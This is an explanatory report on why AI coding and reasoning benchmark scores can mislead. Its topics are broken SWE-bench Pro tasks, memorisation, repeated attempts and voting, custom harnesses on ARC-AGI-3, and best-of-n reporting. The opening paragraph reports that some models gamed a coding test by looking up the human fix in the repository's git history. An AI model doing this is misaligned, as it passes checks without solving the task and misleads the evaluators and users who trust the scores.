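Some models also found the answers during the test. A codebase normally comes with its git history, the record of every change, and if the tester keeps the later part, a model can look up the human fix. Epoch deletes that part when it runs Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes this way. Unlike memorisation, this fault is easy to correct. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes continuing to use Pro after changing the software so that models could not access the fixes.

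### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

On 8 July 2026, less than five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It didn't give the other 445 tasks the same review, so it could have missed some faults.

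Pro had many of the same kinds of faults as Verified. In one task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. But Pro also had many tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of public tasks. Another 25% or so of the benchmark is broken in ways that would mostly make correct solutions fail, so a model that solved everything else would score about 75%. The agents' figures give about 77%. The top score of 80.3% is above both, though the excess is much smaller than Mythos's on Verified. As before, a broken test may still accept some correct solutions.

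Scale welcomed OpenAI's criticism of the older benchmark. Bing Liu, Scale's head of research, said in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) that the older benchmark's limitations were "core motivations" for building Pro. Scale has said much less about criticism of Pro. In late October 2026, its page for Pro still called the benchmark contamination-resistant and didn't mention OpenAI's audit.

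### OpenAI as author, competitor and auditor

OpenAI helped to create Verified, competed on it and then declared it unfit for use. Its audits came at convenient times for the company. Anthropic had the highest published score on Verified when OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports Pro scores of 58.6% for OpenAI's model and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but omits Pro from the table at the top of the announcement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* pointed out that OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder also suggested a strategic reason for the February audit, since rivals, especially open models, may look better on a contaminated benchmark.

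OpenAI's findings are hard to dismiss as tactics. Anyone can look up the pylint and sympy tasks and see that OpenAI described them correctly. OpenAI included its own model among those that had memorised fixes, and in July it had to admit that its February advice was wrong. Others reached similar conclusions. Epoch now labels Verified "Flawed", and both the LessWrong audit and Artificial Analysis's decision came before OpenAI's verdict on Pro. Anthropic reported in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 launch that its own checks had flagged possible memorisation on part of Verified and Pro.

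The exact percentages deserve less trust. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI never said which tasks it judged to be broken. In 2024 it had published its reviewers' verdicts on every task. Without the new verdicts, nobody can check the 82 tasks or rescore old models on the other 418. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of any audit, a description of the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second score would show how much of the gap between two models depends on the flawed tasks.

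### What developers report for coding now

OpenAI didn't name a successor to Pro. It had already used two other coding tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Expert-SWE, at the top of its GPT-5.5 announcement. Expert-SWE is an internal benchmark of long tasks that would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* noted that OpenAI gave no results for competitors. By November, OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 included FrontierCode, from its customer Cognition.

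Anthropic kept Verified and Pro in its Opus 4.7 release, with the footnote about memorisation. It also added an internal coding test, on which it compared the model only with its predecessor. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with a benchmark called CursorBench. Private tests like these are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't check them for narrow or lenient grading the way they checked SWE-bench.

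Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index. The change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. The SWE-bench team has moved on to other kinds of task, including ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. Even with a newer set of bug fixes, passing the tests would not show whether a fix is good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes.

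Scale's 858 held-out tasks could help measure how much memorisation has affected Pro, through the same kind of comparison that Epoch made with FrontierMath. In Scale's early results, GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks and 14.9% on tasks from the startups' private code, but the private code may simply be harder. The held-out tasks would make a fairer comparison because they come from open-source projects with the same kind of licence as the public ones. Scale has said it won't publish results for them on its leaderboards.

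## How much of a score comes from extra computing at test time?

A developer can raise a model's score by using more computing power while the model answers, without retraining it or changing the benchmark. Researchers call this test-time compute. In the best-known cases, running the same model many times per question added 5 to 19 points to its score.

### Three ways to buy points

The simplest way to use more computing at test time is to let the model reason for longer, as a higher reasoning effort setting does. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens it used. Each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points, so each further point took more tokens than the one before.

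Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study published by Microsoft, found that the gains varied by type of task and shrank as problems got harder. Longer answers were sometimes a sign that the model was struggling. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the models' wrong answers also tended to use more tokens than their right ones.

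A tester can also ask the same question many times and submit the most common answer. Developers label a 64-answer vote "cons@64", short for consensus. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten mistakes. In 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 26 times on average and each mistake about 4 times. The right answer loses fewer than one in a thousand of these votes, so the model's score on the problem rises from 40% to almost 100%.

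Majority voting works only if the model's wrong answers are scattered. If a model answers a problem 64 times, and gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer averages 32 votes and the right answer 26. The right answer then wins the vote only about 20% of the time, so voting halves the model's score on that problem.

A selector can do better than a vote because it examines the attempts instead of counting them. It may be a second language model, a scoring model trained for the job or, for code, a set of tests. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but a vote will still give the wrong answer if any one mistake is more common than the right answer. A good selector can still pick the right answer. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased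 Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. That share is the most a selector could achieve, and a real selector falls short whenever it mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

According to the online guide *Reasoning & test-time compute*, OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest with one answer per question, 83% with a vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring step chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, which doesn't have o1's training in long reasoning, scored about 12%. Most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o therefore came with a single answer, although that answer already included a lot of reasoning.

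### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, using two settings that OpenAI had specified. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing.

All the extra computing went into more attempts. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both used about 56,000 tokens per sample. ARC Prize's post doesn't explain how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into an answer. François Chollet, who wrote the post, guessed that a second model was guiding a search through possible lines of reasoning.

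The larger run scored 11.8 points higher than the smaller one, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing. On the 400 public tasks, the gain was 8.7 points. Chollet argued that giving GPT-4 more computing could not have produced these results, and the size of the gain supports him, since GPT-4o had scored only 5%. But even the smaller run used a lot of computing, about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and ARC Prize reported no score for a single sample.

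OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. It has changed its estimate for the same runs twice.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $17–20 | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | About $600 (o1-pro) | About $200 | $20,000–30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

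At first, ARC Prize published a cost only for the smaller setting, $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, and said the larger one had used roughly 172 times as much computing. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the $17–20 figure but mistakenly reports 33 million tokens per puzzle, which was the total for all 100. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports the jump from about $3,000 to about $30,000. ARC Prize's May 2025 paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, puts the larger run at $20,000 per task.

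These revisions mattered because ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit. The 75.7% score qualified in December 2024. At the March price, the same run would have cost about $20,000, and at the latest price it costs $2,680. ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its current table after the last change. That row lists the smaller public run at $66,772, but at $80 per million tokens the run would cost about $8,900.

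Even at the latest price, the larger semi-private run comes to $456,000, or about $38,000 for each additional task it solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

Neither preview result came from a model that customers could use. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 didn't offer the preview's level of computing. At medium effort, the released model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The model and its training had also changed, so the two December preview runs are better evidence of what extra computing adds than a comparison with the released model.

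ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model had returned answers to the easier tasks first. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%.

### Grok 3's 64-answer vote

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (February 2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held only a week earlier. The text described this as a cons@64 score, which uses the most common of 64 answers to each problem. People disputed xAI's chart because it put this score beside rivals' single-answer scores, including 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

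With one answer per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%, both behind o3-mini, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025). The vote raised Grok 3's score by 16 points and Grok 3 mini's by about 9, to 90.8%. This put Grok 3 ahead of Grok 3 mini, and both ahead of o3-mini.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports that Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied to OpenAI's staff, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had also published scores based on voting, but Tech Edition (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's earlier charts mainly compared its own models. A vote over 64 answers is a legitimate test condition, but the distinction is fair because a chart that uses voting for only one company's model can't show which model is better.

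Another user of X then plotted nearly every model at cons@64. He thought Grok looked good on that chart and said OpenAI's single-answer scores for o3-mini deserved more scrutiny, because one answer at high effort can take a lot of computing that the score doesn't show. Nathan Lambert objected that nobody knew what any of the scores had cost, according to *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025). His objection applies to OpenAI as much as to xAI, since even two single-answer scores may have required very different amounts of computing.

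*Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks without any extra attempts. But xAI labelled its scores inconsistently. It disclosed the vote behind the AIME score but didn't say how it had obtained Grok 3's 84.6% on the science test GPQA. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes that score as the result of another 64-answer vote.

### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

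Anthropic reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, the model scored 63.7% with one attempt per task and 70.3% with parallel attempts and a selector that chose among them, both on 489 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic also reported two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 77.2% with one attempt and 82% with parallel attempts.

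According to R&D World, Anthropic reached the 82% by having the model write several solutions to each task and discarding those that broke tests the model was allowed to see. An internal scoring model then chose one of the rest. This procedure doesn't use the hidden tests that decide the score, so a customer with a good way to choose among solutions could do the same.

Anthropic was the clearest of the three companies. Readers could compare its ordinary score with those of other companies, and Anthropic said that its parallel method wasn't available in the released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For o3, ARC Prize published the sample and token counts, more detail than xAI gave, but even the smaller of its two results used six samples per task. xAI's disclosure was the least useful because its own single-answer scores contradicted the comparison its chart suggested.

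Anthropic's labels still need careful reading. *Claude Sonnet 4.5* says the 77.2% used "no test-time compute", yet the model could spend up to 200,000 tokens on reasoning. Anthropic evidently meant that it didn't use parallel attempts. Other people also tend to drop the distinction when they repeat the scores. *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK* cited the 82% score when it said that the model had raised the state of the art.

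Outside companies disagreed about whether the method was practical. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* says the company tried majority voting but gave it up because the extra cost was unrealistic for everyday use. The makers of the coding tool Trae took the method further and raised their score from 60.6–62.6% with single attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70.6% with a selector, although their final system may have used other models too.

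### How long did customers wait?

Defenders of high-compute scores usually argue that the scores show what is possible, and that falling prices will soon bring the same result to everyone. The first argument is sound for readers who want to know whether a well-funded laboratory or government could solve a valuable problem, since they should care about the best result money can buy. A customer choosing a coding assistant should care much more about the price.

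We can test the second half by looking for a later model that matched each score at an ordinary price. The waits in this table are upper limits, because a model released before the one listed may also have matched the score at such a price.

| Score with extra attempts | Later score at an ordinary price | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified: 70.3%, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2%, September 2025 | 7 months |
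| Grok 3, AIME 2025: 93.3%, February 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 96%, November 2025 | 9 months |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1: 87.5%, December 2024 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 97.5%, November 2026 | 23 months |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because both models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, though the later model may have used more tokens per task. The AIME questions had been public for nine months when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so contamination could have raised its score.

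High scores on ARC-AGI-1 probably took less than 23 months to become cheap. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* compares the o3 preview's cost of about $4,500 per task with the much lower cost of GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. But GPT-5.2 Pro was still a premium product, at 12 times the token price of the standard GPT-5.2 in The Decoder's price table. By November 2026, high scores were clearly cheap, as GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.5% at $0.06 per task, according to results reproduced by thezvi.

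So the defence holds up fairly well, since customers waited months rather than many years to get the same scores for less. The old runs did not get cheaper. ARC Prize first priced o3's tokens at about $60 per million and now prices them at $80. The savings came from better models, some of which may also have been trained more on ARC-style puzzles. A high-compute result in 2024 couldn't guarantee that this would happen, and OpenAI got the publicity in the meantime. Four months after the demonstration, the strongest public model that ARC Prize had tested was the released version of o3, which scored 53%.

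Developers have also started to sell extra computing directly. Scientific American reported that xAI charged $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 for a version that uses multiple agents. A headline score describes a real product if the developer sells the setting that produced it and gives the price in the announcement.

### Plotting score against cost

After the o3 test, ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of any result it reports. In June 2025, its *Which AI reasoning model is best* listed a cost per task beside each score and found no overall winner. It recommended o3 for the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost.

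ARC Prize's 2026 leaderboard plots score against cost, with a line joining each model's effort levels. These lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases, which a single score wouldn't show. The plot leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, which excludes o3's 1,024-sample run under all of ARC Prize's estimates of its cost.

The cost charts in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 launch are likewise more informative than a bar chart of best scores. Developers can also compete on cost once a benchmark is saturated. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2 Astra scores only one point higher than Sol but costs almost three times as much per task.

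A developer can still make its model look better through the settings it chooses for a rival. Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's first chart the "most comical and extreme" because it showed how much Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs at maximum effort. A chart that showed Fable only at maximum effort would hide the cheaper settings available to customers. Mowshowitz also notes that some of OpenAI's charts include no competitors at all.

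The scale of the cost axis also affects how large the differences between models look. On a linear axis that runs up to o3's $4,560 per task, every model that costs less than $45 falls in the leftmost 1% of the chart. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the cost by ten, spreads those models out, but it also puts o3's two runs just over two steps apart, which makes a 172-fold difference look modest.

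Price is also an imperfect measure of computing, because developers set their own prices and can change them. ARC Prize's cost estimates for o3 rose tenfold and then fell by more than four-fifths, though the computing used did not change. Token counts don't depend on price, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

Cost per task can be misleading when a model fails most of the tasks. The released o3 cost $2.52 per task on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort, far less than the preview's thousands of dollars. But it solved only 2.9% of the tasks, so each correct answer cost about $87.

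## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

A developer can also raise a score by changing the harness, without necessarily using more compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The 99.9% run was about $7,000 cheaper. The 37-point gap is about twice the largest gain that o1, o3, Grok 3 or Claude got from repeated attempts.

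### Scoring play against people

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to experiment. In tu93, the player explores a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to find out how each behaves. In s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms, and has to work out which control does what.

ARC Prize scores each level by squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for that level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the baseline. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level. The median is easier to match, so if ARC Prize switched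 to it, models gained some points without playing any better.

ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A player could get that score by finishing every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on roughly half the levels and failing the rest.

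A model's score is ambiguous in the same way. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. So most of the points Astra lost in its 62.7% run were probably on levels it never finished.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same interface, with no tools and no features specific to one developer. The model received each board as text and replied with an action.

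The main reason was to compare models fairly, since identical software can't explain why one model scores higher than another. ARC Prize also argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with an unfamiliar task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

A custom harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder reported that a model using the custom Duke harness scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. If ARC Prize had accepted such harnesses, its scores would partly have measured how well the designers understood the games.

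Still, even a minimal harness involves design choices, and those can change. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread about a model that scored 1.5%, ARC Prize announced that it had rewritten its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Scores from before and after that change come from slightly different tests.

### OpenAI's two settings

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* tried to explain why both models had scored below 1% on the benchmark. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, then used Codex and Claude Code to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. The analysis covered 160 recorded runs and identified three recurring errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

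OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's games. On 29 July, OpenAI published a different explanation, attributing much of Sol's confusion to the harness.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, but Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. If a model worked out on its twelfth move that a yellow key opens only the left-hand door, it would have to work this out again on the thirteenth unless it had put the rule in its note.

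The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 boards. Games can last far longer, and some of the notes ARC Prize later published from Astra's games date from after frame 700.

OpenAI replaced both of these features with settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex:

- **Retained reasoning.** With each request, the harness passes along the ID of the model's previous response, and OpenAI's system restores the earlier reasoning to the conversation. On move 13, the model can read what it worked out about the door on move 12.
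- **Compaction.** When the conversation gets too long, a summary takes the place of the older material. A rule from the first level can stay in the summary after the boards that revealed it have gone.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth of the earlier total. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's version.

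OpenAI didn't report scores with only one of the settings switched on, so it's unclear how much each contributed. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. OpenAI says this makes little difference because most of the text is boards, which take about one token per character.

The experiment complicates ARC Prize's May analysis. A model that keeps forgetting its own conclusions will look like a poor reasoner, and this forgetting may have caused some of the errors. But OpenAI retested only Sol, so this explanation remains a guess for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

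OpenAI published Sol's score of 38.3% on the public games five days after ARC Prize had listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on the semi-private games, then the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presented the result as a challenge to Anthropic's lead, even though the two models were scored on different games. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If that ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

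ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also reported that ARC Prize and Chollet would allow general features of a developer's interface, but not software built for the benchmark. They acknowledged that the models might not have been tested under equal conditions. The disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the common harness limited OpenAI's model more than Anthropic's.

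### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For OpenAI, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness on the 55 semi-private games at six effort levels.

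| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

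With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

With effort set to none, Astra should produce little or no private reasoning for the adapter to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. This doesn't fully fit OpenAI's explanation of the July result. Compaction may account for most of the gain, or the adapter may keep more of the model's visible text. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of these features.

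In the Standard harness, effort made a large difference to Astra's score, but more effort did not always help. Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. With the adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other. The well-known 99.9% was the highest of the six, slightly above the score at maximum effort.

In both harnesses, the run with no reasoning effort was also the most expensive, and the run with maximum effort was the cheapest. A model that reasons less probably makes more moves, and each move adds the cost of processing the long record of the game again. Even the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

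ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on games that Astra solved with both at the same effort level. On those games, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The comparison covers 167 pairs of game and effort level, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran every public and semi-private game at all six levels. It therefore leaves out most of the games on which the Standard harness did badly.

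The claim that Astra matches people also depends on the adapter. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch post quotes praise from Kamradt that cites this figure.

### How 99.9% ended up beside 7.8%

The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's score as 99.9% without naming the harness. Many news reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Three days later, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* in TNW acknowledged that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison.

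The comparison makes it look as if OpenAI's new model, Astra, gained 92 points on its predecessor, Sol. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points came from switching Astra to the adapter. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 99.9%, but this comparison is rough because Sol's score is for the public games. Astra played far better than Sol in both comparisons, so the improvement was large even though the press exaggerated it.

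Some reporters accurately presented both results on the first day. Buntz (2026) put them in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The programmer Simon Willison gave both scores and their costs on his blog, and noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result to compare with them.

The mistake is easy to repeat because ARC Prize's *Results* lists Sol's 7.78%, Opus 5's 30.16% and Astra's 99.95% in a single column headed "ARC-AGI-3". A chart of that column would show a leap between July and September that comes partly from a change of harness.

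### Harnesses from outside companies

Other companies have built harnesses that raise Claude Opus 5's score as much as OpenAI's features raised Astra's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 5 completed every level using the company's open-source toolkit for AI agents.

This harness writes the newest board to one file and adds it to a log of the game so far. When it has no moves left to play, it calls the model, which can search the log and write and run its own scripts. The model then saves a list of moves to another file, and the harness plays them and records the results. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the run, or about 29 per game.

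Strands Agents compares its score of 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the official score is for the 55 semi-private games, and the Strands Agents run covered 25 games, the size of the public set. Anyone can play the public games and adjust a harness until it handles them well, so its 99.95% is weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar games than Astra's 99.9%.

Nvidia also built a harness, AVO, with which Opus 5 scored 100%. Neither TNW nor Strands Agents says which games Nvidia used. Strands Agents contrasts AVO with its own harness, whose code it has published.

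The Strands harness and PRO-LONG, the research system it is based on, both let the model run code, so they do much more than improve its memory. When ARC Prize tried Astra with PRO-LONG on tu93, the model wrote one program to solve the maze, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

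Purpose-built software can make even a small model competitive. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a small open-source language model that treated each game as a programming problem and played by writing and running Python. The team later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That is higher than any OpenAI model's reported score with the Standard harness, but the scores come from different games, and competitors could prepare their models and software for the benchmark.

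### The December results

ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December 2026, with scores from both harnesses for newer models. Faisal reported the Standard scores below and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 points |
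| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 points |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't list the harness. That run almost certainly used the adapter, since Fable's Standard score is 81.2%.

The choice of harness changes which developer is ahead. OpenAI leads by 2.3 points with the adapter, and Anthropic by 10.9 points with the Standard harness. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the three models, while the Standard scores span 31 points.

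Readers can't convert one kind of score into the other by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the gap is almost three times as large for Argon as for Fable. Fable may be better at writing useful notes, or Anthropic's memory features may add less than Google's. The two scores for each model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Isolating the model or testing the product

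| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness: 62.7% | How well the model learns a game when it has to write down whatever it wants to remember, under the same conditions as its rivals |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter: 99.9% | How well it learns a game with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it |
| Claude Opus 5, Strands harness: 99.95% | How well a team can do with Opus 5, a set of programming tools and what appear to be the public games |

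ARC Prize's case for a common harness is strongest for comparing models from different developers. Fable 5.2's lead in the Standard harness can't be due to better memory software from Anthropic, because every model used the same software. Outsiders can also read the notes a model carries forward in that harness, whereas with OpenAI's adapter, even ARC Prize can't see the retained reasoning.

But identical conditions can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that deletes it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. A model trained to keep good written notes will do better in the Standard harness, even if it is no better at working out the rules of a game.

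The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next but had no scratch pad, whereas a model in the Standard harness has written notes but loses its private reasoning between moves.

OpenAI's point that its own products use these settings is persuasive for people who use ChatGPT or Codex, but less so for companies that build their own software on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it has previously traced low benchmark scores to generic harnesses that dropped the model's reasoning. Some of those companies have probably made the same mistake, and the Standard score may be closer to what they get. TNW's objection that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model goes too far. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT and Codex, and TNW itself notes that any developer can use the adapter's features.

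After the Astra test, ARC Prize sensibly decided to report both scores for future models, with a label for each harness. The Standard score alone would have led readers to seriously underestimate what Astra could do with ordinary memory features, while the adapter score alone would have shown three developers almost tied in December and hidden the large differences between their models in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's distinction between general features and benchmark-specific software also looks sound. The adapter provides memory but no strategies for particular games, and it worked on games that ARC Prize hadn't published.

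The policy doesn't stop a developer from advertising only the higher score, as OpenAI did in its opening paragraph on the day ARC Prize published both. ARC Prize could make this less misleading by splitting the ARC-AGI-3 column in its table of results and asking developers to name the harness whenever they quote a score. It could also run GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private games with their developers' memory features. Readers could then compare Astra's 99.9% with earlier models' scores under similar conditions.

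## Which model version and which run gets reported?

ARC Prize published Astra's score at every effort level and with both harnesses. Developers seldom publish that much detail about their own tests. By launch day, a developer may have several versions of a model and several runs of each, and readers see only the results the developer chooses to publish.

A developer that picks the highest score gains a few points from luck, even if it ran every test honestly, as in the FrontierMath example of choosing among ten checkpoints. This selection bias grows with the number of results to choose from. With 27 equally good versions and random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

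If the true score is μ, the random error has standard deviation σ, and the developer reports the best of n results, the expected reported score is

μ + σ·m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

| Results to choose from (n) | m(n) | Overstatement if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.5 points |
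| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The same formula applies whether the results come from different versions, repeated runs, prompts or effort settings. These choices multiply, so three versions, three prompts and three effort settings make 27 combinations. A team could try them all without thinking it was gaming the test. Running a model several times makes its score more accurate if the developer reports the average, but less accurate if it reports the best run.

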